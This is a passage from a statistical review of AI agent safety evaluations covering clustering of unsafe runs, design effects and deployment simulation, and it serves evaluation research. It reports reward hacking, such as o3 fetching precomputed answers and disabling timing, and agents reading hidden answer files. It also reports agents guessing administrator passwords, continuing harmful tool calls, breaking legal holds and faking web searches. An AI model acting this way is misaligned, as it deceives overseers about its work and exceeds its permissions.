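|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 models writing single programs | 99 × 5 | 0.59–0.95 |
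| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | One small coding agent | 128 × 8 | about 0.66 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | Two models with web search | 165 × 64 | 0.30–0.77 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | Eight set-ups, half with web search | 50 × 64 | 0.50–0.74 |

Mustahsan and colleagues class an ICC of 0.75 or more as good reliability, because the agent then gives consistent results on each question. That label would be misleading for safety, because an agent that leaks a password every time it runs three particular tasks, and never on any other task, has an ICC of 1.

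They also recommend a standard error that treats all runs as independent. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, it would give an interval of 21.3% to 24.1%. The interval in their results, unlike the first, reflects the variation between questions and runs from 14.0% to 31.4%.

### Agents differ in which tasks they fail

Some tasks are hard for every agent, and some agents are better at everything. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, has one number for each of these:

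log-odds of success = ability of the agent − difficulty of the task.

The Rasch model assumes that two agents of equal ability have the same chance of success on any given task. Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, relax this assumption with a beta-binomial version of the model. Each combination of agent and task gets its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution around the Rasch prediction. A single parameter, κ, sets how much correlation remains between runs of one agent on one task.

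Buran and Čadek fitted both versions to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The beta-binomial version fitted markedly better on both. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but it showed that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty in that ranking.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in systems that repeatedly searched software for known security flaws. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 points higher than the binomial one (standard error 21) on predicting data left out of the fit. Letting flaws differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones did not improve the predictions.

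The extra correlation may arise because an agent has a lasting weakness on a particular task, or because an outside server failed during that agent's runs of the task. Running the same agent on the same task again on another day would help distinguish these causes. The small coding agent repeated its tasks in two separate sessions, and its number of successes per task had a correlation of 0.92 between the sessions, so the differences between its tasks were mostly lasting.

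### One task can supply most of the failures

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on only four tasks. Each task required the agent to work with specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. The configurations varied the information given to the agent, its reasoning, its instructions to check its work, its time limit and its underlying model. Each configuration was run five times per task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

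Like a hurdle model, the analysis treats whether a run clears a hurdle separately from how well it scores after clearing it. A completed run clears the hurdle if its score beats that of a trivial answer by a set margin. Among runs that did so on the three tasks where the specialist was the stronger model, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. The other 46% was between configurations, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation (ICC) of roughly 0.46.

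The rate of failure to clear the hurdle varied far more between tasks. It was 0.5% of completed runs on the most reliable task, 4.7% and 8.7% on the next two, and 53.8% on the galaxy task. Across all four tasks, about 16% of completed runs failed, and four fifths of those failures were on the galaxy task. Without that task, the pooled rate would be about 4%.

On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, the specialist was weaker than the agent's own model, so the agent should have ignored it. Agents still used it in 99.8% of runs. Repeating this task gives a very precise estimate of how often agents make the mistake on it, but doesn't show how often they make it on other tasks.

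### Repeated measurements of unsafe behaviour

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) gives an early example of extreme clustering in unsafe behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program. The model wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing so that the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

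METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run.

METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function there. The tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. Instructions made little difference on one task. When METR added a request not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with real research, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

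Part of the 43-fold difference may come from how METR looked for cheating. On HCAST, another language model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, reviewers started with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. They found many failed attempts to cheat that the scores had not revealed. METR compared the two screening methods on runs by an earlier Claude model and found that each missed cases the other caught. The true HCAST rate is therefore probably higher than 0.7%, though undercounting is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

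More recent rates are higher but have different denominators. METR (2026), in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more, whereas the 0.7% for o3 was a share of all runs. A rate among successes can rise because tasks get harder, even if the agent cheats no more often. Suppose an agent cheats its way to success in 4 of 100 runs and solves the task honestly in another 76. Cheating then accounts for 5% of its successes. If it cheats equally often on a harder task but solves it honestly in only 21 runs, the share rises to 16%.

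In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, which made the model's abilities hard to measure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if METR counted cheating runs as failures, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs would have removed data from some of the most informative tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that every model it analysed tried to cheat in some runs of its cybersecurity tests, and that the rate of attempts showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

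In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) studied variants of the same situation instead of repeated runs. They took 157 records of agents using tools, cut each one off at a risky decision, and changed one feature at a time, such as whether anyone reviews the action before it takes effect. This gave 1,249 test items, about eight per record. They asked 20 models for the next action, and three language models judged whether each action was safe.

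Shang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap that resampled whole sources, which can make the intervals much wider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely on 16.9% of items. The margin of error would be 2.1 percentage points if all 1,249 items were independent, and 5.9 points if items from the same source always agreed.

The most capable models acted unsafely on 5–7% of items when the request could be carried out safely and on 27–40% when it could not. The rate was higher in the second case for all 20 models, and every 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Removing human review made 45 of 86 previously safe responses unsafe. Small changes to a situation can thus matter more than its source. These rates describe a single action at a chosen point, so they are closer to a hazard than to the share of runs affected.

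Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled four models 100 times on each of 90 risky prompts, at the setting that minimises randomness. For every model, fewer prompts had no failures than in a test with three samples per prompt, as one would expect if some prompts have a small chance of failure on each sample.

Broadwater models the responses as independent and warns that this may understate the uncertainty. The estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but that only shows that the average for these 90 prompts was estimated precisely. For one model, 5.4% of 9,000 responses were harmful, with a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points if the responses are independent. If the ICC between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the margin for new prompts would be 3.3 points.

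### Can success data stand in for safety data?

Success data show that independence is a poor default assumption, but they are a weak guide to the ICC of unsafe behaviour. One reason is mathematical. The ICC is τ²/[μ(1 − μ)]. If no task has a risk above *p*ₘₐₓ, then τ² cannot exceed μ(*p*ₘₐₓ − μ), so

ICC ≤ (*p*ₘₐₓ − μ)/(1 − μ) ≤ *p*ₘₐₓ.

The ICC of unsafe runs therefore cannot exceed the risk on the most dangerous task. An ICC of 0.7, which is typical for task success, requires a task on which the agent acts unsafely at least 70% of the time. If the risk is at most 5% on every task, the ICC is at most 0.05, however strongly the agent's successes cluster. With 20 runs per task, even an ICC of 0.05 would nearly double the variance of the estimated rate of unsafe runs. METR found that o3 cheated in every run of one task, so evaluators cannot rule out a high ICC in advance.

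An agent can also be more consistent when it should act than when it should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes data-analysis tasks of both kinds. GLM-5.3-Flash got 26 of 48 "go" tasks right at least once in three attempts, and 15 of them right all three times. Of 31 "stop" tasks, it got 10 right at least once and only 4 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the "stop" tasks. With so few tasks, the difference for either model could be partly chance, but these results don't support applying a consistency figure from one kind of task to the other.

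Success and cheating also have different causes. An agent's success depends on how hard the task is for it, while cheating also depends on whether a shortcut is available, such as the visible scoring function on RE-Bench. Two equally hard tasks can therefore carry very different risks of cheating. It is reasonable to use an ICC for success to plan a first pilot, but not to calculate a published safety bound.

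### Why a pooled rate depends mostly on the task mix

A pooled rate is an average of the rates on individual tasks, weighted by how many runs each task has. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds in 20% of runs on one task and 80% on another. The overall rate is 35% if the first task makes up three quarters of the runs and 65% if the second does. They point out that running more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

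The effect is much larger for unsafe behaviour, because the rates can differ by a factor of 40 or more. This table mixes tasks at o3's HCAST rate (0.7%) with tasks at its approximate RE-Bench rate (30%). The ICC column assumes all tasks of one type have the same risk, so differences within a type would raise the ICC.

| Share of runs on RE-Bench-like tasks | Pooled cheating rate | Share of cheating runs from those tasks | ICC between runs of a task |
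|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | none | 0 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 30% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 83% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 15% | 98% | 0.17 |

Every row uses the same model. The ICC also changes with the mix of tasks, which is another reason not to apply one evaluation's ICC to another.

When two models are tested on different mixes of items, the less safe model can have the lower pooled unsafe rate. In AURA-Eval, the highest unsafe rates among the most capable models were 7.4% on items with a safe option and 40.0% on items without one. The lowest rates among general open-weight models were 12.0% and 57.9%. Suppose model A has the first pair of rates and model B has the second. If 80% of A's items lack a safe option, its pooled rate is 33%. If only 20% of B's items lack one, its pooled rate is 21%, so B looks safer even though it is worse on both kinds of item.

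Testing both models on the same tasks prevents this reversal. The size of the difference still depends on the mix of tasks, unless one model is worse by the same amount on every task. With a separate rate for each type of task, a developer can reweight the rates to match the work the agent will do.

The definition of failure also affects how models compare. Broadwater tested Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B on the same 90 prompts. Gemma's failure rate was 4.3 times GPT-OSS's when only harmful responses counted as failures, 11.4 times when failures to refuse also counted, and 2.5 times when gibberish counted as well.

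Using the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise, but only if the two agents go wrong on the same ones. Let *r* be the correlation between their true rates across tasks. The variance of the difference is

(τ_A² + τ_B² − 2*r*τ_Aτ_B)/*T* + (*q*_A + *q*_B)/(*Tm*).

If *r* is near 1 and the agents vary equally between tasks, the first part almost disappears. Using the same tasks gains nothing if each agent has its own dangerous tasks, because *r* is then near zero or slightly negative. The poor fit of the plain Rasch model suggests that agents do differ in this way, at least in which tasks they succeed at.

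Suppose two agents each run 100 tasks ten times. Agent A always acts unsafely on five tasks, agent B always does on two of those five, and all other runs are safe. The agents therefore differ on only three tasks. If neither were safer overall, all three differences would favour the same agent a quarter of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.25, however many times each task is run. Treating the runs as independent would instead compare 50 unsafe runs in 1,000 with 20 in 1,000 and give a p-value of about 0.0003.

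Capability rankings have the same weakness. When Zhou and colleagues compared models by resampling whole problems, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking at the 95% level.

### Hand-picked tasks, few repetitions and shared seeds

Intervals for new tasks assume that the tested tasks are a random sample of a larger population, which is rarely true. Wiedmann and colleagues chose their four tasks to pose different challenges. Zhou and colleagues used the newest public problems and note that few were of medium difficulty for the models, which raises the ICC. They also used a low randomness setting, which raises it further. METR's result for a single RE-Bench task shows that o3 had at least one task with a very high risk, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work.

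Evaluators can account for shared origins among items, as Shang and colleagues did, only if the benchmark records which items came from the same source or template.

With few repetitions, a common way of calculating the ICC gives values that are too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues got 0.428 from two runs per question, 0.341 from eight and 0.304 from 64. Their formula treats all the variance in the questions' average scores as variation between questions, but part of that variance is random variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract that part. In their data, a pilot of two or three runs on half the problems estimated the ICC on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

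That precision is harder to reach for rare unsafe behaviour. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which develops a method for evaluations with few trials, notes that even its 80-trial reference values are estimates from a finite sample. If none of a task's 80 runs is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 3.7%.

Missed incidents also distort the ICC. If reviewers overlook half of all affected runs at random, the measured rate halves, and so does the measured ICC when such runs are rare. If they check tasks already under suspicion more closely, the measured ICC rises, because the extra checking raises the measured rate only where it was already high.

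Random seeds can hide another level of clustering. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in an experiment, and evaluators often reuse the same few so that others can reproduce their results. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same seeds and measured how often false notes took over in agents that save notes and read them back later. The choice of seed seemed to explain only 2.0% of the variance when they used three seeds, but it explained 68.8% when they used nine.

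The design effect was 3.75, so five runs on the same seed, one by each model, gave as much information as 1.33 independent runs. In a control condition, going from three seeds to 44 changed the share of runs in which false notes took over by as much as 68 percentage points. Comparisons between conditions on the same seed were much less affected, with design effects of 1.14 to 1.47. An evaluator who needs an absolute rate should therefore use a new seed for every run. One who is comparing two agents can run both on the same seeds but still needs many seeds.

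## Experiments on what follows an unsafe action within a run

Repeated runs show that unsafe behaviour is concentrated in certain tasks, but not whether one unsafe action leads to another. To test that, researchers write unsafe actions into an agent's history and observe what it does next. The planted actions make no difference in some experiments and make a rare violation nearly certain in others. The effect depends on the model, its instructions and whether the next harmful step is ready to execute.

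### One choice after three harmful actions

For *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Each lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four next steps, two safe (report the problem and stop, or pause for a review) and two unsafe (carry on, or go further). In one scenario, a student who has bought a leaked exam paper and studied from it must decide whether to keep using it. Seventeen models each made one choice per scenario.

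Under neutral instructions, six models never chose an unsafe step, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If the scenarios are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on each model's rate of unsafe choices. The average harm scores of the four named models imply that each reported the problem and stopped in 87 to 97 scenarios and asked for a review in the rest. Five other models chose an unsafe step in 37% to 76% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate.

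The planted history may not explain those high rates, because Rodríguez Salgado never combined the neutral instructions with a harmless history. The order of the options also affected the rates for some models. Rearranging them lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 76% to 47%.

When the instructions also pressed the models to stay consistent with past conduct, the four leading models chose unsafely in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same pressure but three safe earlier actions, no model chose unsafely in more than 8% of scenarios, so the pressure alone did not cause the high rates. Smaller models from the same companies changed much less, with Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 14% and GPT-5.4 nano 7%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models are better at continuing a pattern from examples, including a harmful pattern.

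A further test kept the pressure and varied how many of the three earlier actions were harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unsafe rate rose from 4% with no harmful actions to 100% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% with one and 98% with two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one, then rose to 76% with two and at least 95% with three. The harmful actions always came last in the history, so the test cannot separate the effect of their number from the effect of their recency.

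This test also repeated the original condition with three harmful actions, and some results changed markedly. Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 91% to about 70%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 22% to 5%. The standard error of the change for Opus would be only about 5 percentage points even if the repeat had used 100 new scenarios, and it used the same ones. Something else apparently differed between the two sessions, and an interval based on the 100 scenarios would not account for it.

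### Resuming an unsafe run

Choosing from a list is easier to score than using tools, but less like what agents do. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) built RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 scenarios with working tools in sealed test environments. A Qwen model with weakened refusals first pursued a harmful request until it had written a harmful tool call, which was not executed. Wu and colleagues then gave this history, including the unexecuted call, to another agent and told it to continue. A protected log recorded whether the second agent carried out the harmful action.

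For comparison, they also tested each agent on a legitimate task in the same environment and, separately, on the harmful request without the history. The table shows the share of the 20 scenarios in which each agent did harm.

| Agent | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Resumed unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
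| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The resumed history contains the harmful request, so only the difference between the last two columns measures the influence of the earlier work. That difference is one scenario for Qwen and nine, all in the same direction, for DeepSeek. Each agent ran each scenario only once, so the individual rates are imprecise. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash's rate of 40% has an exact 95% interval of 19% to 64%.

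The remaining 5% to 60% of resumed runs did no harm, but they may include timeouts and failed attempts as well as recoveries. Wu and colleagues report safe completions only for a second test, in which they cut the history off about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. In 20 runs at each point, GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 1, 4 and 1, and completed the task safely in 7, 6 and 1. At the earliest cut, 95% of its runs were therefore harmless but only 35% were recoveries. DeepSeek did no harm in 60 such runs but completed none safely. It timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved.

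All six harmful GLM runs, from five scenarios, followed a cut that left a complete tool call waiting, and none followed the 38 cuts that fell partway through text or reasoning. An action that is ready to execute may matter more than the length of the unsafe history, though this is based on only six runs.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed simulated investments with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them towards environmental goals. GPT-4o mini gave way to the messages, but newer models kept to their instructions for 30 steps. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already strayed, and continued it for ten steps. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the profit goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. All the models inherited the same run, so another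 run might have given different results.

In a variant where the goal changed partway through, several models invested new money correctly but did not sell the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as continued drift, because the instructions required agents to use the whole budget. For an evaluator, this raises the same counting problem as a private file left publicly readable.

### Copying an earlier decision

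An agent can also repeat an earlier decision that was correct. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 small models work through ten requests in a row, such as deleting old files. The models had to keep the seventh file because it was under a legal hold. The third file was an ordinary one in half of the tests, while in the other half it had been under a similar hold that the legal department had lifted, so deleting it was correct.

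That one correct deletion raised the violation rate in all 13 models, though by less than four percentage points in three of them. The rate rose from 5% to 53% for Nemotron-3.5 and from 0.5% to 23% for Qwen3.5-9B.

Tian and colleagues then edited the record so that the agent seemed to have skipped the earlier file, and changed nothing else. This made the agent more likely to skip the protected file as well. The same edit to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the original effect. This is strong evidence that agents copy their own decisions, so an earlier action that no reviewer would flag may cause a first unsafe action. A regression that includes only whether the previous action was unsafe would miss this cause.

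Unsafe behaviour that starts spontaneously can also recur. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play runs of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a memory of earlier games. They hid a file containing the answer in the agent's file system and counted reading it as cheating. Three models cheated at least once in their 20 runs, and two others never did. The agents that cheated often played several games before they first did so, and then almost always cheated again.

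Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive, but the agent also learns where the file is when it first cheats. That would make later cheating easier even if the agent were no more willing to cheat than before. Telling some agents the location in advance, with no cheating in their history, would separate the two explanations.

Sinha and colleagues planted arithmetic errors and found that asking models to check their own work did not fully stop errors from leading to more errors. Deleting older turns from the history helped, but this only suits tasks that don't require long memory. If an agent's earliest instructions include a safety rule, deleting older turns could remove the rule along with the errors.

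### A safety rule far back in the history

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* tests whether agents still follow such a rule when it is in the history but far from the current request. Its benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to delete a data file but back it up first. The conversation then turns to Kyoto and architecture for 84 messages before the user asks the agent to resume the deletion. In half the tests, the user repeats the backup rule at this point. Each scenario also has a version without the digression, which makes four conditions, and each model ran every condition five times.

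OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the history was short or the user repeated the rule. The rate rose to 12.4% when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. No run contained an earlier unsafe action, so this increase is not a cascade.

The paper's main measure pairs the two long conditions and counts the pairs in which the agent was safe when the user repeated the rule and unsafe when the user did not. For GPT-5.5, this happened in 11.5% of 515 pairs, with a 95% interval of 6.4% to 17.1% from a bootstrap that resampled whole scenarios.

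If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.115 × 0.885/515), or 1.4 percentage points, and the interval would be 8.7% to 14.3%. The published interval is 10.7 points wide instead of 5.5. Therefore

- design effect ≈ (10.7/5.5)² ≈ 3.8
- ICC ≈ (3.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) ≈ 0.7
- effective sample size ≈ 515/3.8 ≈ 136 pairs

The same calculation gives a rough ICC for each model.

| Model | Rate | Published 95% interval | Interval if pairs were independent | Approximate ICC |
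|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 6.4–17.1% | 8.7–14.3% | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.7% | 4.9–13.0% | 6.3–11.1% | 0.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.9% | 4.5–14.0% | 6.4–11.4% | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 6.8% | 3.3–11.4% | 4.6–9.0% | 0.6 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 9.1% | 5.6–13.0% | 6.6–11.6% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.8% | 21.6–34.2% | 23.9–31.7% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 4.3–13.4% | 6.1–10.9% | 0.6 |

These values are about as high as the ICCs for task success in the previous section, even though the violations are much rarer. If the estimate is right, GPT-5.5 must fail in this way at least about 70% of the time in at least one scenario, because the ICC cannot exceed the risk in the most dangerous scenario. A customer who repeated one randomly chosen scenario ten times would have a 71% chance of seeing at least one such failure if repetitions were independent, but only about a 22% chance under a beta-binomial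 model with this ICC.

Forgetting may be the cause. Adding the rule back to the current request lowered Qwen3.5-4B's rate from 27.8% to 3.7%, so the model could usually follow the rule when the request included it. But an agent might also take a request made 84 messages later, without the rule, as a sign that the user no longer cares about the backup. The long histories were only about 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is short for an agent at work, so the results do not show how the rate would change over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

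The paper also proves a result about agents that keep meeting opportunities to break a rule. Suppose an agent that has been safe so far breaks the rule at opportunity *k* with probability at least ε*ₖ*, whatever its history. Then

P(no violation in *n* opportunities) ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε*ₙ*) ≤ e^(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₙ*)).

If the sum of the ε values grows without limit, the right-hand side falls to zero and a violation is certain to happen eventually. A positive hazard at every opportunity is not enough to guarantee one. If the hazard starts at 1/2 and halves each time, an agent has a 29% chance of never breaking the rule.

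To apply the result, a developer needs a minimum hazard that holds for every safe history, which an average rate does not supply. The high ICC for GPT-5.5 suggests that many scenarios carry little risk, so 12.4% is not a minimum. SCARBench also measures only one resumed task per run, so it cannot show whether the hazard persists. *SafetyDrift* (2026) reports that all agents in its experiments eventually reach a violation without supervision, but finds sharp points of no return in only some types of task.

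### How first violations arise

Agents often break a rule long before they could have forgotten it. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examined 170 unsafe runs by 12 models and found that in 93 of them the first unsafe behaviour came within the agent's first two turns. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) studied agents that periodically replace their history with a summary. In 10 of the 12 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before the first summary, so a summary that left out the rule cannot explain those violations. They typically came within about the first 30 steps of a 1,400-step run.

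First breaches of permission came later in *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients. Among runs that achieved all the required outcomes, 35% of first breaches fell in the first third of the run, close to the 33% an even spread would give. Breaches depended more on the task than on the stage of the run. In 68% of the cases where a model breached permission in one of the test's simulated worlds, it did so in at least two runs of that world.

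These timings come only from runs with a violation. To estimate a hazard, an evaluator also needs to know how many clean runs were still in progress at each step.

Obstacles can raise the risk of unsafe actions partway through a run. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which every legitimate repair was blocked. All the detected unsafe requests, such as attempts to guess an administrator's password, came after the agent had seen enough evidence to recognize the barrier. Such requests occurred in 18.0% of runs by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.1% by GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests were much rarer when agents had a tool for reporting that they were blocked.

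*Breaking Bad* (2026) measured an internal signal in a Qwen model that tracks whether a task is going badly. In 85% of cheating runs, the signal was higher in the three turns before the cheat than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. If the pressure from a failing task persists after the first cheat, unsafe actions could cluster without a cascade.

Instructions to keep working add to this pressure. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), such instructions raised the violation rate of three open-weight models from 38.9% to 68.8%. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found 439 pairs of runs in which the agent broke a rule only when it had both these instructions and automatic reminders to continue. Half of those violations came before any reminder. The instructions and reminders also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41, so some of the extra violations could come from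 the agent taking more actions rather than from a higher hazard per action.

### From planted histories to real runs

The experiments by Tian and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues show that an agent's recorded history can change its next action, but not how much of the clustering in ordinary runs arises this way. A planted history puts every agent in a situation that some would almost never reach by themselves. If GPT-5.5 rarely takes a first harmful action, for example, its response to a history of three is weak evidence about its own runs.

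Selection could also work in the other direction. Agents that take a first unsafe action in an ordinary run are probably doing a task that encourages such actions, and may be more likely to continue than the average agent in a test where that action was planted. Replaying runs in which an agent acted unsafely on its own, with and without the unsafe action, would avoid both problems.

Where possible, Rodríguez Salgado switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results probably overstate the effect of history on agents that reason. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the finding by Sinha and colleagues that reasoning removed the influence of earlier errors. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to respect locks on files. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke this rule in 12.8% of its attempts on files whose lock status had not changed since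 the start, compared with at most 0.4% with reasoning.

Reasoning does not always help. In a simulated telephone company, Tian and colleagues still found more violations after a correct precedent in all four models they tested with reasoning on. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites. When asked directly about the pages, reasoning models recognised 90–97% of harmful tasks as ones to stop, yet agents confirmed harmful actions while doing the tasks.

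A single choice also cannot show how long a cascade lasts. If the 40% to 95% in RogueHandoff were the chance of continuing after every unsafe action, the geometric model would give clusters averaging 1.7 to 20 actions. But that chance could change after the first harmful call, which was written for the agent, because the agent would write the next one itself. In a real run, the agent would also see the results of its actions, such as an error message or a user's complaint, which might stop it or prompt it to hide what it had done.

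There is even less evidence on whether agents correct themselves unprompted. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares how well agents repair damage, but the agents are told to repair it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that two large studies of hazards in agent runs model only a single terminal event. In runs that continue after a violation, evaluators would need to record separately whether the agent stops, undoes the damage and reports it.

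## Rates from monitored traffic and simulated deployment

Evaluators usually choose tasks that are likely to elicit unsafe actions, so their results don't measure how often agents act unsafely in ordinary use. Developers can estimate that rate by monitoring real traffic, or by replaying old conversations with a new model before its release. Both methods can cover far more cases than a test suite, but developers' published figures mostly lack the counts that outsiders need to adjust for clustering.

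### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's replay method is Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
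3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Have another language model grade every response for each kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool returned. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not let OpenAI use their data.

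OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 turns, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. In 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so 7 times.

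For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the observed rate was 35.2.

Chance cannot explain an error that large. If the forecast came from about 200,000 simulated turns, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, about three of those turns were flagged. The exact 95% interval for three events would run from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and even its upper end is an eighth of the observed rate. Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor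 of about 2.5.

### What a rate per turn leaves out

The graders label only one turn per conversation, so the study cannot show whether bad turns are spread across many conversations or concentrated in a few. If every conversation had ten turns, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns could mean anywhere from 35 to 352 affected conversations in 100,000. OpenAI could find out by grading one more random turn from each flagged conversation. For a rare behaviour, the share of these extra turns that are also bad is roughly the ICC. At the observed rate of calculator hacking, this would take only about 250 extra gradings for a sample of 700,000 turns.

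The error bars in the paper and its appendix are binomial standard errors, which do not account for dependence within users, conversations or weeks. The test for new kinds of misbehaviour also assumes independent sampling. It gives 95% confidence of noticing any new kind that occurs in at least 2.9 of 100,000 turns, if there are at most ten new kinds and the audit never misses one that appears ten or more times in the sample. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a single case, because calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour it could have found in these releases.

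The rate estimated from a simple random sample of turns has binomial variance around the rate in the traffic sampled, however strongly bad turns cluster in that traffic. The GPT-5.4 sample has about 700,000 turns from about 700,000 conversations, so few conversations can have contributed more than one turn. The usual binomial interval is therefore about right for the rate in the two weeks sampled, but it is too narrow for later weeks, when users will bring different requests.

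Williams and colleagues found that, at the median across categories, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, though the largest changes came between models. They note that OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployment, which could have caused some of the variation. Chance probably contributed too. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,500 conversations a week, so a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a typical week.

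Even moderate variation between weeks can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the weekly rate of calculator hacking has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean. At a mean rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns, a sample of 700,000 turns contains about 246 cases, and the binomial margin of error is ±12%. If the sample covers only two weeks, variation between weeks widens the margin for future traffic to ±43%. The ICC between turns in the same week is only about 0.00003, but with 350,000 turns per week it produces a design effect of 12.

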